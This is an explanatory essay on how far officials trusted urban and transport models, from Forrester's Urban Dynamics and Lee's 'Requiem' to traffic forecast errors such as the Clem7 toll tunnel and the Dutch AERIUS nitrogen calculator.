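The clearest test of the model's authority began in October 1972, when the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave Forrester's group about $210,000 to refine the model and apply it to Lowell, a declining mill town in Massachusetts. HUD insisted on an advisory committee that included some of the model's harshest critics. The committee wanted published data or literature to support each relationship in the model, and rejected nearly all of them for lacking it. When Forrester's group asked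 the members to propose alternatives, HUD replied that the committee's failure to correct a weak hypothesis was not evidence for keeping it.

Both sides had a point. Without a rival model, the committee could not tell Lowell, which had 12 per cent unemployment, what to do. But if critics have to supply a better theory before anyone will listen to their objections, people will accept the first model simply because it has no rival. HUD had put money into the model and served a president who might have liked its conclusions, but it checked the model, rejected it and never extended the contract.

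Alfeld thinks Lowell benefited from the advice. The school board gave up an inexpensive building, an empty factory where it had been holding classes, reasoning that the town needed jobs more. Six months later Wang, a computer company, bought it and moved in 1,000 jobs. Alfeld also admits that nobody could separate the model's effect from everything else happening at the time. His team had calibrated the model to Lowell's growth curve, but their only hard data on the city's past housing and employment came from the census and some newspaper stories. *A Systemic Shift* adds that, some months before the HUD contract began, the city council had rejected a slum-clearance plan after residents protested.

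Other places used only the parts they liked. In Concord, the wealthy small town where Forrester lived, a group of residents wanted to stop growth. They dropped the material about lost jobs and decaying housing and kept the theory of migration. The town bought building plots along its scenic roads and limited the extension of utilities. A house that sold for $42,500 in 1970 was worth over $300,000 in 1990. Alfeld became planning director in Marlborough and based a plan on the theory without ever mentioning *Urban Dynamics* or simulation, so something other than the computer persuaded the council there.

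Later writers have credited or blamed Forrester's model for much more. The web page *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved* credits it, in the page's title, with ending the crisis. Bunk's *Model Metropolis* calls the theory "dangerously influential", and *A Systemic Shift* holds that it helped to turn American opinion against social housing. It is well documented that the designer Will Wright drew on Forrester's book when he made the computer game SimCity, released in 1989. The claim about public opinion is much harder to establish, because many of Forrester's admirers who opposed social housing had opposed it before they read him.

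### San Francisco and Pittsburgh

Two earlier simulations had stronger official backing but less effect. Under HUD's Community Renewal Program, San Francisco and Pittsburgh commissioned models to help plan the renewal of run-down districts. San Francisco's, built by the consultants Arthur D. Little, simulated the housing market, dividing the city's housing into pieces of about two acres. It was meant to predict how landlords and builders would respond if the city changed its zoning, enforced its building code or cleared a site. Highway Research Board proceedings from 1967 describe the model as unusual because it did not use travel costs or location. Its households therefore had no reason to prefer a home near work.

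The University of Pittsburgh and the firm CONSAD built the Pittsburgh model. It borrowed from Lowry's earlier simulation of the same region and was supposed to link forecasts of employment, housing and shops.

Neither San Francisco's model nor Pittsburgh's became a working tool for the planners who had ordered it. San Francisco spent about $500,000 on its model but found it too expensive to use. In Pittsburgh, the model's parts never formed the system that the city had been promised. Garry Brewer's book *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and the Consultant* (1973) is the main study of both failures. DeLeon (1973), in *Problems in Urban Modeling*, explains that Brewer judged the models on pragmatic, technical, theoretical and ethical grounds. By these standards, a competently programmed model could still fail because no official could use it, or because its builders had promised more than they could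 deliver.

Brewer looked for the causes in the dealings between three groups. Politicians wanted answers, officials had to manage contracts for work they couldn't assess, and consultants had an interest in sounding confident. Brewer (1972), reviewing another book on urban analysis in *A Book Review of New Tools for Urban Management*, attributed the main constraints to politics, economics, administration and day-to-day operation.

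These models persuaded their sponsors to believe in a product that did not yet exist. The damage was mostly wasted money and time. The San Francisco and Pittsburgh models were abandoned, so they couldn't mislead a planning committee about a particular street. The two cities are therefore poor examples of officials deferring to a computer, although critics of modelling often cite them alongside cases where officials did.

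### Lee's seven faults

The planner Douglass Lee published *Requiem for Large-Scale Models*, the most famous attack on large city models, in 1973, the same year as Brewer's book. He argued that the models had achieved none of their goals, and that for each goal there was either a cheaper method or a better question to ask. He listed seven faults, which he called "sins".

- Hypercomprehensiveness: the modellers tried to reproduce a whole city in one go, and expected the result to serve too many purposes.
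- Grossness: for all their size, the models gave results too coarse to act on. Alfeld admits this of *Urban Dynamics*, which could not help an official decide on a zoning request or choose which street to repave.
- Hungriness: the models needed huge amounts of data. Twenty facts about each of 30 districts makes 600 numbers. Splitting the city into 300 districts, to cure the grossness, raises that to 6,000, and a table of trips between every pair of districts adds 90,000 more.
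- Wrongheadedness: the equations did not always do what the modeller believed they did. For example, a modeller might describe families as choosing homes by price when the program really just repeats the pattern of the last census.
- Complicatedness: with 20 variables there are 190 pairs that might interact, and with 40 there are 780. Errors can build up through these links, and soon nobody can tell why a result came out as it did.
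- Mechanicalness: computers round numbers off and work through a problem in steps, so a result may come from the procedure instead of the theory.
- Expensiveness: models on this scale cost hundreds of thousands of dollars before they produced anything useful, and then cost more to run.

Lee advised modellers to start from a particular policy problem, choose a method to suit it and keep the model simple enough for its users to understand. This is good advice for avoiding another failure like San Francisco's, but it offers less protection against a model that people use and trust too much. New York's square-root law for fire companies was cheap, simple and aimed at a definite problem, yet people still argue about whether it misled anyone.

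Britton Harris, a lifelong defender of large models who had summed up the 1967 meeting of model-builders, answered Lee two decades later in *The Real Issues Concerning Lee's "Requiem"* (1994). He argued that planners have to work out a plan's consequences before carrying it out, and that a change in one part of a city affects the others in ways that are hard to follow unaided. Forrester had made the related point in 1971 that everyone who makes a decision uses a model, if only a mental one, so the choice is which model to use. Their argument fairly answers the charge of hypercomprehensiveness, because a planner who studies housing alone will miss its effect on traffic. It does not answer the charge of wrongheadedness. A large model with mistaken equations may be worse than a rough guess, because people know that a guess may be wrong.

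Helweg (1979), in *Large-Scale Urban Modeling*, had already suggested as a compromise applying Forrester's technique to one sector of a city at a time, such as education.

In a planning journal in 2014, *Forty years after Lee's Requiem* examined whether the field had got beyond the seven sins, and Batty, in *Can It Happen Again?*, raised the same question about the new enthusiasm for "smart cities". Some of Lee's list has dated, because computing power that was out of reach for a city in 1973 is now cheap and data are far easier to get. But cheap computing makes complicatedness worse, because it removes a reason to keep models small, and plentiful data have not led to much testing. Rickwood (2011), in *Modelling in Urban and Regional Planning*, thought that one branch of the field, the simulation of cities as complex systems, would gain from a moratorium on new models while researchers found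 ways to check the existing ones.

### Where the authority came from

The San Francisco model's size helped persuade people. Forrester's model was small enough for its nine stocks to fit on one page, but it impressed readers with its scope, because it claimed to give a single explanation for 250 years of growth and decay in any American city.

The computer mattered more. Few people had access to one in 1969, and *A Systemic Shift* argues that this gave Forrester's diagrams novelty and authority that other planners' diagrams lacked. Every box in the diagrams looked the same, whether it stood for something well known or for a guess, and readers who wanted the numbers had to look up the equations elsewhere in the book. HUD's committee had a worse problem, because its members couldn't run the program themselves and didn't trust Forrester's group to interpret it for them. But Forrester had published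 his assumptions, which most people don't do for their mental models, and this allowed Rider to rebuild the model and find the weak half of the conclusion.

A surprising result is appealing because it looks like something only a computer could have discovered. Forrester said, "with a high degree of confidence", that intuitive solutions to complex social problems would be wrong most of the time. Officials who accept this lose the usual way of checking a model, because any disbelief they feel about its output becomes one more example of faulty intuition. But a mistaken model will also produce surprising results, so an overseer can't tell from surprise alone whether a model is right.

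In recollections reprinted in *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved*, Forrester said that an audience needed three to five hours to understand the model, and that city officials and black residents of the inner city grew steadily angrier during that time. Unless they were a captive audience, he said, they would walk out before they had "understood and accepted" the point about low-cost housing. He took their anger as a stage on the way to understanding, although they were the people in the room who knew most about what happens to a family when the city pulls down its home.

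Sponsors also gave the models authority. A grant from HUD to test a model could easily look like approval of it, and MIT's name and Forrester's record in computing reassured people who couldn't judge the equations. Later, some sponsors paid for models because of the authority they carried. From 1980, Alfeld built models for the company developing Palm Coast, a new town in Florida. The company wanted to convince state officials that it didn't need to build all its affordable housing at the start. Alfeld says the company's planners learned a lot from the models and used them to restrain its sales staff. He also says the modelling was most intense before public hearings and died down once the company had its building permits.

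## How wrong have traffic forecasts been, and were officials misled or willing?

The accuracy of traffic forecasts is much better documented than that of the city simulations of the 1960s. When a road or railway opens, researchers can count its users and compare the total with the forecast officials had when they decided to build. They have done this for well over a thousand projects. The results are good evidence of how wrong the forecasts were, but much weaker evidence of why they were wrong or whether officials believed them.

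### The four-step model

Forecasters of large road and rail schemes have traditionally used a four-step travel model. Before the first step, they divide the region into zones. Trip generation estimates how many trips start and finish in each zone, given its homes, jobs and car ownership. Trip distribution matches the starts with the finishes, often with a gravity model, which the first section used to explain calibration. Mode choice divides the trips among cars, buses and trains. Route assignment places the car trips on particular roads. The National Academies' *Estimating Toll Road Demand and Revenue* (2007) describes travel demand models as the basis of toll-road forecasts too.

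The table below uses invented figures to estimate how many of one suburb's morning commuters would use a proposed tunnel. In the last column, the forecaster has set every rate 10 per cent too high.

| Step | Rate | Correct result | Every rate 10 per cent too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip generation | 0.8 work trips from each of 10,000 homes | 8,000 | 8,800 |
| Trip distribution | 30 per cent go to the city centre | 2,400 | 2,904 |
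| Mode choice | 75 per cent of those drive, one to a car | 1,800 | 2,396 |
| Route assignment | Half of the drivers use the tunnel | 900 | 1,318 |

A reviewer would probably find each of the higher rates reasonable, but together they make the tunnel forecast 46 per cent too high. If the four errors were independent, some would be high and others low, and the typical error in the final forecast would be about 20 per cent. A small bias in the same direction at every step can therefore produce a much larger error than random errors of the same size. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), cite earlier research in which errors from the early stages grew in the later ones.

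The last step, assigning trips to routes, can also introduce errors. The crudest method sends every driver down the quickest road, even if that road would then jam. Equilibrium assignment moves drivers between routes until none of them could save time by switching. *Empirical study of daily link traffic volume forecasting* describes a comparison in Barcelona in which the equilibrium method was valid in every case and the crude one was unacceptable. But both methods start from the table of trips produced by the earlier steps. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, says that treating this table as known and fixed "can strain credibility" over 20 or 30 years, partly because of induced demand, the extra travel that a big new road creates. Models that let the table change are more realistic but harder to calibrate.

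### What the counts show

Flyvbjerg's team collected 210 projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998 at a cost of about US$59 billion. For each project, they compared the traffic forecast available at the decision to build with actual traffic in the first year of operation.

Rail passenger numbers were on average 51 per cent below forecast, leaving out two German lines that the team treated as outliers, and 40 per cent below with those lines included. Road traffic was on average 9.5 per cent above forecast, but the errors went both ways. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 per cent, and a quarter by more than 40 per cent. The rail result comes from only 27 projects, and the team chose all 210 projects for the availability and quality of their data, so the exact averages are less reliable than the contrast between rail and road.

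Rail costs also exceeded forecasts, by 45 per cent on average according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. If benefits are proportional to passenger numbers, the two errors together would have reduced a forecast benefit of two dollars for every dollar spent to about 67 cents.

Toll-road forecasts are also too high on average. Traffic on more than 100 privately financed toll roads worldwide averaged 23 per cent below forecast. The National Academies report that Standard & Poor's, a credit-rating agency, found toll-road forecasts to be 20 to 30 percentage points more optimistic than forecasts for free roads. The average shortfall is larger in Australia, where first-year traffic on toll roads was 45 per cent below forecast, according to Frontier Economics, a consultancy.

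### Whether forecasts have improved

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors found no improvement in the accuracy of traffic forecasts over 30 years. The error in Danish road forecasts rose from 3 to 55 per cent in about a decade. Forecasters had calibrated their models to the oil crises of the 1970s, when traffic fell, and kept the same assumptions after traffic started to grow again.

A larger study, the National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (NCHRP Report 934, 2020), is more encouraging. It covers about 1,300 road projects in six American states and four European countries. Traffic averaged about 6 per cent below forecast, and the average error, regardless of direction, was 17 per cent. On nine out of ten projects, traffic was between 38 per cent below forecast and 37 per cent above it. The National Academies calculated that only about 5 per cent of the errors were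 big enough to change the number of lanes a road needed. That is reassuring about ordinary roads, but many of the projects were routine work such as resurfacing, which involved no decision about how many lanes to build.

The recession that began in 2008 explains most of the average shortfall. Each extra percentage point of unemployment in the opening year was associated with about 3 per cent less traffic. After adjusting for this, average traffic goes from 6 per cent below forecast to about 1 per cent above, but the spread of errors barely narrows. Full travel models had an average error of 17 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for extending past traffic counts.

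More recent forecasts in the collection were more accurate. For projects that opened in the 1990s, the average error was 28 per cent. The National Academies warn that traffic may have become easier to predict without forecasting itself getting better. Car ownership and the number of women in paid work grew quickly until the 1990s and pushed traffic above forecasts, but this growth had largely ended by the 2000s. States also build fewer big projects than they used to.

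Lost records make it hard to decide between these explanations. Agencies often threw their forecasts away, and the older ones that survive tend to be for major projects. Comparing old forecasts with new ones therefore partly means comparing large projects, such as bridges, with small ones, such as repaving. One agency that had kept nearly all its forecasts since the early 2000s supplied 44 per cent of the projects.

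The team also studied six projects closely, and in all six the forecast had been too high. For a bypass in Cynthiana, Kentucky, most of the error came from one input, the amount of traffic entering from outside the area. At the Indian Street Bridge in Florida, traffic was 60 per cent below forecast. Correcting the figures for jobs, population and fuel prices reduced the gap only to 56 per cent, and the team could not explain the rest. The team also obtained archived model runs for three projects and reran them all, including models at least 15 years old, so such files are worth keeping.

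Early results for 19 newer American rail lines suggested a modest improvement in forecasts. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 68 per cent of these lines carried less than four-fifths of the forecast passengers, compared with 84 per cent in their own sample. Fare cards now allow much more detailed checks. *Improving Transport Demand Forecasting* compares 2015 forecasts for the Hoekse Lijn, a railway near Rotterdam that became a metro line, with card records from 2020 to 2025. That period began with a pandemic that forecasters could not have allowed for in 2015. According to the study, systematic checks of this kind are still uncommon.

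### The forecast that came true

The best-known accurate forecast is Daniel McFadden's for BART, the rail system that opened around San Francisco in the 1970s. McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, predicted that it would carry 6.3 per cent of trips to work, while the official forecast was about 15 per cent. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent, as McFadden recalls in Access Magazine.

McFadden thought gravity models too coarse for the job. They lump people together by zone, which throws away facts such as whether somebody has a car available, and they give little help with a kind of transport that a city doesn't have yet. His team surveyed individual travellers and modelled the choice each of them faced. In its simplest form, with only two options, his model is:

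share choosing rail = e^R ÷ (e^R + e^C)

R and C are scores for rail and car, which fall as a journey gets slower, more expensive or more awkward. If the car's score is 1 higher than the train's, about 27 per cent of people facing that choice take the train, and if it is 2 higher, about 12 per cent do. The analyst uses existing journeys to estimate how much each minute or dollar affects the score, and can then score a train that isn't running yet.

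This was a real test of the forecast, and the team went back to the same people in 1975. But McFadden says the forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would go by bus once BART was running. The team would have missed both errors if it had checked only the total, and the errors might not cancel out in another city.

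McFadden also had an advantage over most forecasters because BART was already under construction, so nobody needed his forecast to get it approved. He attributes the official figure to loose gravity-model calculations and some "boosterism".

Promoters sometimes object to judging a project by its first year, since travellers need time to change their habits. BART gives them some support. Melvin Webber, who helped to set up the first studies of BART's effects, gave the figures in Access Magazine in 2001. Planners had expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400, but about thirty years after opening the system was carrying 313,000 trips on a weekday. By then the district had 34 per cent more people and the system had extra lines, so the later total doesn't vindicate the forecast for 1975.

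### Clem7

In Brisbane, the forecasters had doubts about how others were using their numbers. The city's Clem7 toll road links the two sides of the Brisbane River, mostly through a 4.8-kilometre tunnel. In 2005 the construction company Leighton and the bank ABN Amro set up a firm called RiverCity Motorway to build and run it with private investors' money. A subsidiary of the engineering company AECOM earned A$2.7 million for the traffic forecasts.

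Much of the evidence of what happened inside the consortium comes from emails that emerged in a later court case. Wendy Bacon published them in *Tunnels And Toll-Roads*, an article critical of a Sydney motorway that Leighton and AECOM were also working on. In November 2005, as the consortium prepared material for Brisbane City Council, Leighton's Peter Hicks told the forecasters that he needed only their "base" case, not their "low" one. Alan Broadbent, a planner at AECOM, wrote to colleagues that the low case was the most realistic and that the base case relied on more aggressive assumptions. He thought the consortium should provide both. The council awarded the contract to RiverCity the following April.

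In May 2006 Broadbent objected that a graph in a presentation for investors no longer showed the low case. A banker at ABN Amro replied that describing the low case would only confuse investors, because their expected return depended on the base case. Denis Johnston, AECOM's principal traffic modeller, asked a colleague whether the slide was "misleading and deceptive conduct". AECOM still supplied a letter for the public offer document. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016), the letter gave the base forecasts but left out a more conservative set that AECOM had prepared with lenders in mind.

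Johnston wrote in July that the sponsors had pushed the assumptions to the values most favourable for revenue while "still in the plausible range". He added that they knew they could later call the forecast the work of experts and pass the risk on to "dumb equity", meaning ordinary shareholders. This is a deliberate version of the error in the last column of the table above. Bacon notes that Hicks, who had not given evidence when she wrote, might see these events differently.

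The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012) reports that the offer document forecast about 100,000 vehicles a day 18 months after opening. Traffic averaged 24,000 a day in the first six months after tolls began in April 2010, and was still around that level two years later. Cutting the toll for cars to A$2, less than half the planned A$4.28, did not prevent RiverCity from going into receivership in February 2011. InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road* reports that the tunnel cost A$3 billion to build and eventually sold for A$618 million, although Bacon puts the building cost at A$2.2 billion.

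Two lawsuits followed. AECOM settled the first in 2015 for A$280 million, according to Bacon. This appears to be the same payment to creditors that Infrastructure Investor's *AECOM settles Australia toll road lawsuit* (2015) reports as $197 million. The trustees of a family pension fund led the second on behalf of 696 investors, alleging that AECOM had no reasonable grounds for its forecasts and had failed to disclose material information. The parties settled for A$121 million about three months before trial, and Omni Bridgeway, which funded the claim, says the settlement involved no admission of liability. Because both cases settled, no judge decided whether the forecast was unreasonable.

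The consultancy Arup also settled a suit over its forecast for an Australian toll road other than Clem7, according to the engineering magazine ENR.

Even the low case was far above the real traffic, according to Bacon. Investors who had seen it would have known that the forecasters had doubts, but they still wouldn't have had an accurate forecast. The sponsors' pressure therefore can't explain the whole error, unless it also inflated the low case.

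### Four explanations of error

Technical limits certainly explain some of the error. *The Traffic Impact of Road Pricing* (Bain and Sullivan, 2024) examined 76 roads, bridges, tunnels and city-centre charging zones, and found that a toll reduces traffic by a median of 25 per cent. In the middle half of cases the reduction ranged from 17 to 44 per cent. If a free tunnel would attract 100,000 vehicles a day, a tolled one might therefore get anything from 56,000 to 83,000, even if the forecaster got everything else right. Only two small studies had previously looked at how much tolls reduce traffic.

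Uncertainty of this kind should produce errors in both directions, and on free roads it roughly does. It doesn't explain rail well, because nine out of ten rail forecasts in Flyvbjerg's sample were too high. Webber adds that few later forecasts for American rail systems came close to the real numbers, even though McFadden had published methods that anybody could use. Consistent error still doesn't prove intent, because many forecasters can share a technical fault that pushes their forecasts the same way, as the Danish forecasters did.

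Planners with optimism bias sincerely believe their forecasts. They concentrate on the details of their project and neglect how similar projects have turned out. Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team writing a school curriculum. The team expected to need 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then admitted that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished and that none he could think of had taken less than seven years. The team carried on and took eight years. Forecasters who never see a count of the actual traffic have even less reason to correct themselves, and the missing records suggest that this is common.

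Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately bending a forecast to get a project approved. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, argued in the 1980s that the most effective planner is sometimes one who can "cloak advocacy in the guise of scientific or technical rationality". Flyvbjerg and colleagues think misrepresentation is the main problem in rail, where promoters compete harder for funds than road-builders do. They collected the causes given for forecasting errors in 234 projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common cause given for rail but not a main one for roads. They admit that this is weak evidence, because people often misdescribe what they do and the data don't fully separate project managers' explanations from researchers'. A researcher who already suspects slanting may well give it as the cause.

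The fourth explanation is selection, which can produce shortfalls even when forecasters are neither optimistic nor dishonest. Suppose a government is considering ten rail lines, each of which would carry 50,000 passengers a day. Its forecasters are honest but imprecise, so five forecasts come out at 35,000 and five at 65,000. The government builds only the lines forecast to carry more than 60,000. Traffic on all five then falls 23 per cent short of the forecast, although the ten forecasts were right on average. The other five forecasts were too low, but nobody finds out because those lines are never built.

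Flyvbjerg's team argues that rail forecasts are too high too consistently for chance, and that this "indicates intent". The most serious difficulty for this reading is that choosing projects by their forecasts would also make the surviving forecasts too high, even without intent. This selection effect could produce an average shortfall of 51 per cent on its own only if forecasts were very imprecise, so it probably isn't the whole explanation for rail. The American road data give it little support. Where states added road capacity, traffic came in slightly above forecast on average, even though a high forecast should matter most for this kind of project. That could be because states receive much of their road money by formula rather than by competing for it with forecasts, or because induced traffic hides the effect.

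Flyvbjerg's team also takes the balanced errors in road forecasts as a sign of "fair play", but this is doubtful. The case for a new road depends on two forecasts, one without the road and one with it. In a study of 35 Danish and British schemes that were still unbuilt in the year the forecasts were for, planners had tended to overestimate traffic on the existing network. If planners forecast too much traffic without the road and too little with it, both errors exaggerate how much the road will relieve congestion, and a traffic count on the finished road reveals only the second. These errors might come from an honest failure to model induced demand, but they help to get roads built.

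Other critics question the psychological explanation. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2019 that the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take and what it will cost, does not adequately explain cost overruns, though their argument was about costs, not traffic. Frontier Economics asks whether forecasting models have technical faults or "merely provide opportunities for optimistic parameter selections". In practice the explanations overlap, because a wide range of plausible values gives a hopeful or dishonest forecaster room to choose.

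### Evidence about what officials believed

All of this concerns the people who made or commissioned the forecasts. Passenger counts can't show whether the officials who approved a project believed its forecast. A slanted forecast could mean that promoters deceived a minister, or that the minister had let them know which answer would be welcome.

The most direct evidence of whether officials were misled or willing is a record of what they asked for. An official who sends a low forecast back for "more work" but accepts a high one at once wanted the high number, whether or not they also came to believe it. Archived model runs would also help, by showing how many versions came before the published one and whether the forecasts rose or fell along the way. It also matters whether the official saw a range and passed on only the top of it.

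Officials' other decisions can also show whether they believed a forecast. A transport minister who expects the forecast crowds should order enough trains for them and budget for the fares. If the same government quietly plans for half the revenue, it didn't believe its forecast. In Bangkok, at least the people who designed the Skytrain seem to have believed theirs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that the forecast was 2.5 times the actual traffic, and that the system ended up with platforms too long for its trains and with trains standing idle. Someone who used the forecast only to win an argument would not have needed to buy surplus trains.

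Where no memos survive, comparing many projects would help show whether forecasts were deliberately inflated. If a national government stopped giving grants that cities could spend only on rail, a city would no longer gain much from an inflated rail forecast. Deliberately inflated forecasts should become more accurate soon after the change, whereas errors from sincere optimism and technical faults should persist. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend this reform as a remedy, and it would also be a fair test of their explanation.

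At Clem7 the sponsors received the forecasters' warnings, so it is hard to say they were misled about the range. The shareholders have a much stronger claim, because the offer document left out the cautious forecasts. It is less clear whether the council was misled. Hicks asked for only the base case for its proposal, but he also said that AECOM's full traffic report would be an appendix, so officials who read it may have been able to find the lower figures. The council also had less reason to look for them, because private investors, not the council, would lose their money if traffic fell short.

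## Why did testing against data fail to expose weak models?

A traffic forecast can be checked against real traffic only after the road opens, when the council has already spent the money. Before the decision, an overseer usually gets a chart showing that the model's output closely matches data from past years, and many early city models had no other test. A close fit rules out some bad models, but it is much less useful for telling a good model from a weak one, because calibration can make both fit the data.

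### Three forecasts for one town

Suppose a town grew from 10,000 households to 15,000 in ten years, and the council wants to plan for the next twenty. One analyst assumes that the town adds 500 households every year. Another assumes that it grows by about 4.1 per cent every year. A third thinks growth will slow as building land runs out, and guesses that the town has room for 20,000 households. All three formulas match both counts exactly.

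| Year | Same number added each year | Same percentage each year | Slowing towards 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 12,500 | 12,247 | 12,679 |
| 10 (today) | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 22,500 | 18,000 |
| 30 | 25,000 | 33,750 | 19,286 |

When models that work differently arrive at the same result, modellers call it equifinality. More data from the same decade would help less than one might expect. At year 5, steady addition and steady percentage growth differ by 253 households, or 2 per cent, which is well within the error of a local survey. The difference is obvious by year 20, but the council will have laid the sewers by then.

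Nothing in the data supports the guess of 20,000, because the slowing formula would fit the two counts just as well with a limit of 16,000 or 100,000. A real land-use model can contain dozens of numbers like this, and its builder can adjust each one to make the output match the past.

Explanations can be equally hard to tell apart. In many industrial cities, richer households live far from the centre. Economists traditionally say that these households accept a long commute in exchange for more space. *Modelling complexity* (Batty and Torrens, 2001) offers another explanation that might fit the same map equally well. It suggests that cities could only grow outwards and plots got bigger as people grew richer, so anyone who wanted a big plot had to live at the edge. A council considering a charge on commuters needs to know which explanation is right. The charge should draw some richer households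 back towards the centre if they are weighing space against travel, but most will pay it and stay where they are if the centre has no large plots to offer.

### Whether anyone can validate a model

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that it is impossible to verify or validate a model of a natural system. One reason is equifinality, which means that different models can fit the same data equally well. The other is that natural systems are never closed, so things the model leaves out can always affect the result. Towns are not closed either, so a modeller can blame a failed forecast on a factory closing abroad, and a forecast may succeed because an outside event cancelled out a mistake in the model.

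Oreskes and her co-authors also point to the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Suppose an analyst reasons that if the percentage formula is right, the town will have 15,000 households, and that since it does have 15,000, the formula is right. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the other two formulas would have given the same number. They accept that agreement with observations can confirm a model, but only partially, and they think models are mainly useful as aids to thinking.

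Rykiel (1996) found the literature confusing because some ecologists called validation essential and others called it impossible. Much of this conflict arose because the two sides meant different things by the word. Although nobody can prove that a model of an open system is true, people can test whether it is accurate enough for a stated purpose, which is usually all a planning committee needs.

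The town illustrates this reply too. If the council wants to know whether a school will be full in three years, the formulas predict between about 16,100 and 16,900 households. These predictions differ by 5 per cent, so the council can probably use any of the formulas without knowing which is true. The same formulas, despite fitting the data perfectly, are not nearly good enough for planning a sewer that has to last twenty years. The reply therefore works only if somebody states the model's purpose before the test and nobody later uses the model for one that requires more accuracy.

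### Tests in a second city

Batty and Torrens describe two traditional rules for a good model. It should explain as much as possible with as few ideas as possible, and it should pass an independent test, which for a city model means a test in a second city. Such tests have been rare, mostly for practical reasons. In an international study in the 1980s, researchers tried to run the same land-use and transport models in different places. The study failed because the data and software were incompatible, and its results were inconclusive.

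Newer models simulate many individual decisions, which makes testing harder still. Batty and Torrens built such a model of the Chicago region, which starts with a few settlements and runs for 200 years. Simulated settlers, or "agents", choose land by seven rules, such as staying near roads or existing buildings. Batty and Torrens chose rules from the literature that seemed plausible. The only output they could compare with the real Chicago was a map of developed and undeveloped land.

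The map looked reasonable, although it had too much sprawl. But the two authors counted 5,040 possible models that could come from their seven rules, and leaving out some rules changed the map dramatically. The model also makes random choices, so 200 runs give 200 different maps, with no obvious way to average them. They concluded that the model was a teaching tool, which seems right.

They do not want modellers to abandon this approach, because leaving out a process that everyone knows is important is also a mistake. They advise modellers to say openly which assumptions nobody can test, and to have other people build rival models.

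### AERIUS and the 70 milligrams

The Netherlands made its building permits depend on a calculation that a government committee later judged unfit for that purpose. Livestock manure gives off ammonia, and engines give off nitrogen oxides. Both settle on heaths, dunes and bogs, where the extra nitrogen harms plants that need poor soil. European law protects many of these places as Natura 2000 sites. A developer can go without a nature permit only if objective evidence rules out a significant effect on such a site, whether from the project alone or combined with others. Otherwise the authority needs an ecological assessment, and it can approve the project only if there is no reasonable scientific doubt that the site will be unharmed.

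A program called AERIUS Calculator supplies the nitrogen figure for both steps. The applicant enters the emissions from a barn, a road or a housing scheme, and the program calculates how much nitrogen will land on each one-hectare hexagon of protected nature. The law has required this calculator since its introduction in 2015, according to the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State, 2025).

The calculator treats any contribution below 0.005 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year as zero. That limit is 70 milligrams, about the weight of three grains of rice. Germany's limit is 21 mol, or nearly 300 grams, according to the Landsadvocaat, the Dutch state's lawyer. Arthur Petersen, a professor in London who gave the Dutch government an expert opinion, put the smallest amount instruments can reliably detect at roughly 10 mol. That is 2,000 times the Dutch limit, so nobody can check a result near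 the Dutch limit by measuring.

In May 2019 the judges of the Raad van State ruled that the programme behind these permits broke European law. Permits stopped, farmers and builders protested, and farmers' organisations pressed their long-standing doubts about the calculations. The government appointed a committee of experts, known as the Hordijk committee after its chair. Its final report, the Adviescollege Meten en Berekenen Stikstof's *Meer meten, robuuster rekenen* (2020), reached different verdicts for different uses:

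- For national policy, the Dutch system of measurements and models was fit for purpose. It could establish accurately enough how much nitrogen fell on protected nature and which sources it came from.
- For permits, AERIUS Calculator in its existing form was not fit for purpose. The uncertainty for a single hectare was many times larger than the limit, which gave the results a false certainty.

A model can estimate a total accurately even when its estimates for the parts are poor, because errors cancel. If the estimates for 100 hectares are each typically wrong by 50 per cent, and the errors are independent, the average for all 100 will typically be wrong by only about 5 per cent. A successful test on the average is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate for the single hectare on which a permit can depend.

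The committee also objected that the calculator used a different method for roads, which excluded nitrogen landing more than 5 kilometres away, while barns had no such cut-off. By the report's figures, only about 30 per cent of ammonia and 10 per cent of nitrogen oxides land within 20 kilometres of the source, so the cut-off left out most of a road's nitrogen.

Even so, the Hordijk committee advised keeping the limit of 0.005 mol for now, because many small amounts can add up. Fifty projects that each put 0.4 mol on the same hectare add 20 mol in total, but a limit of 0.5 mol would count each of them as zero. The committee proposed raising the limit as national policy reduced the overload. In the meantime, it wanted the calculator to use one method for all sources and to average the results over larger areas with the same type of habitat.

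### "Best available" and "good enough"

Five years later, the Raad van State called AERIUS the best available instrument, even for individual projects, and described its models as extensively validated. The Raad van State was asking whether anyone had a better method, while the committee had asked whether the results were accurate enough for permits. Their judgments therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the best available method can still be too inaccurate for that use.

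The claim that the models were "extensively validated" also needs a distance limit. In a letter to the government, the research organisation TNO (2022) noted that nobody had validated them for individual projects beyond 20 kilometres. The calculator now stops at 25 kilometres for every kind of source, a cut-off that the courts accepted in 2023. This treats roads and barns more equally. But if the committee's figures are right, the calculator calculates a project's nitrogen down to 70 milligrams per hectare while leaving out most of what the project emits.

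The Raad van State had a good argument against treating small results as zero. The uncertainty is proportionally the same for small sources as for large ones. If the calculator gives 0.3 mol and the true value could be three times higher or lower, it lies between 0.1 and 0.9 mol. In that case 0.3 is a poor estimate, but zero is worse, and it always underestimates the deposition, which allows more nitrogen. PBL (2025), the Dutch environmental assessment agency, similarly warned against confusing the accuracy of AERIUS with the choice of a limit for permits.

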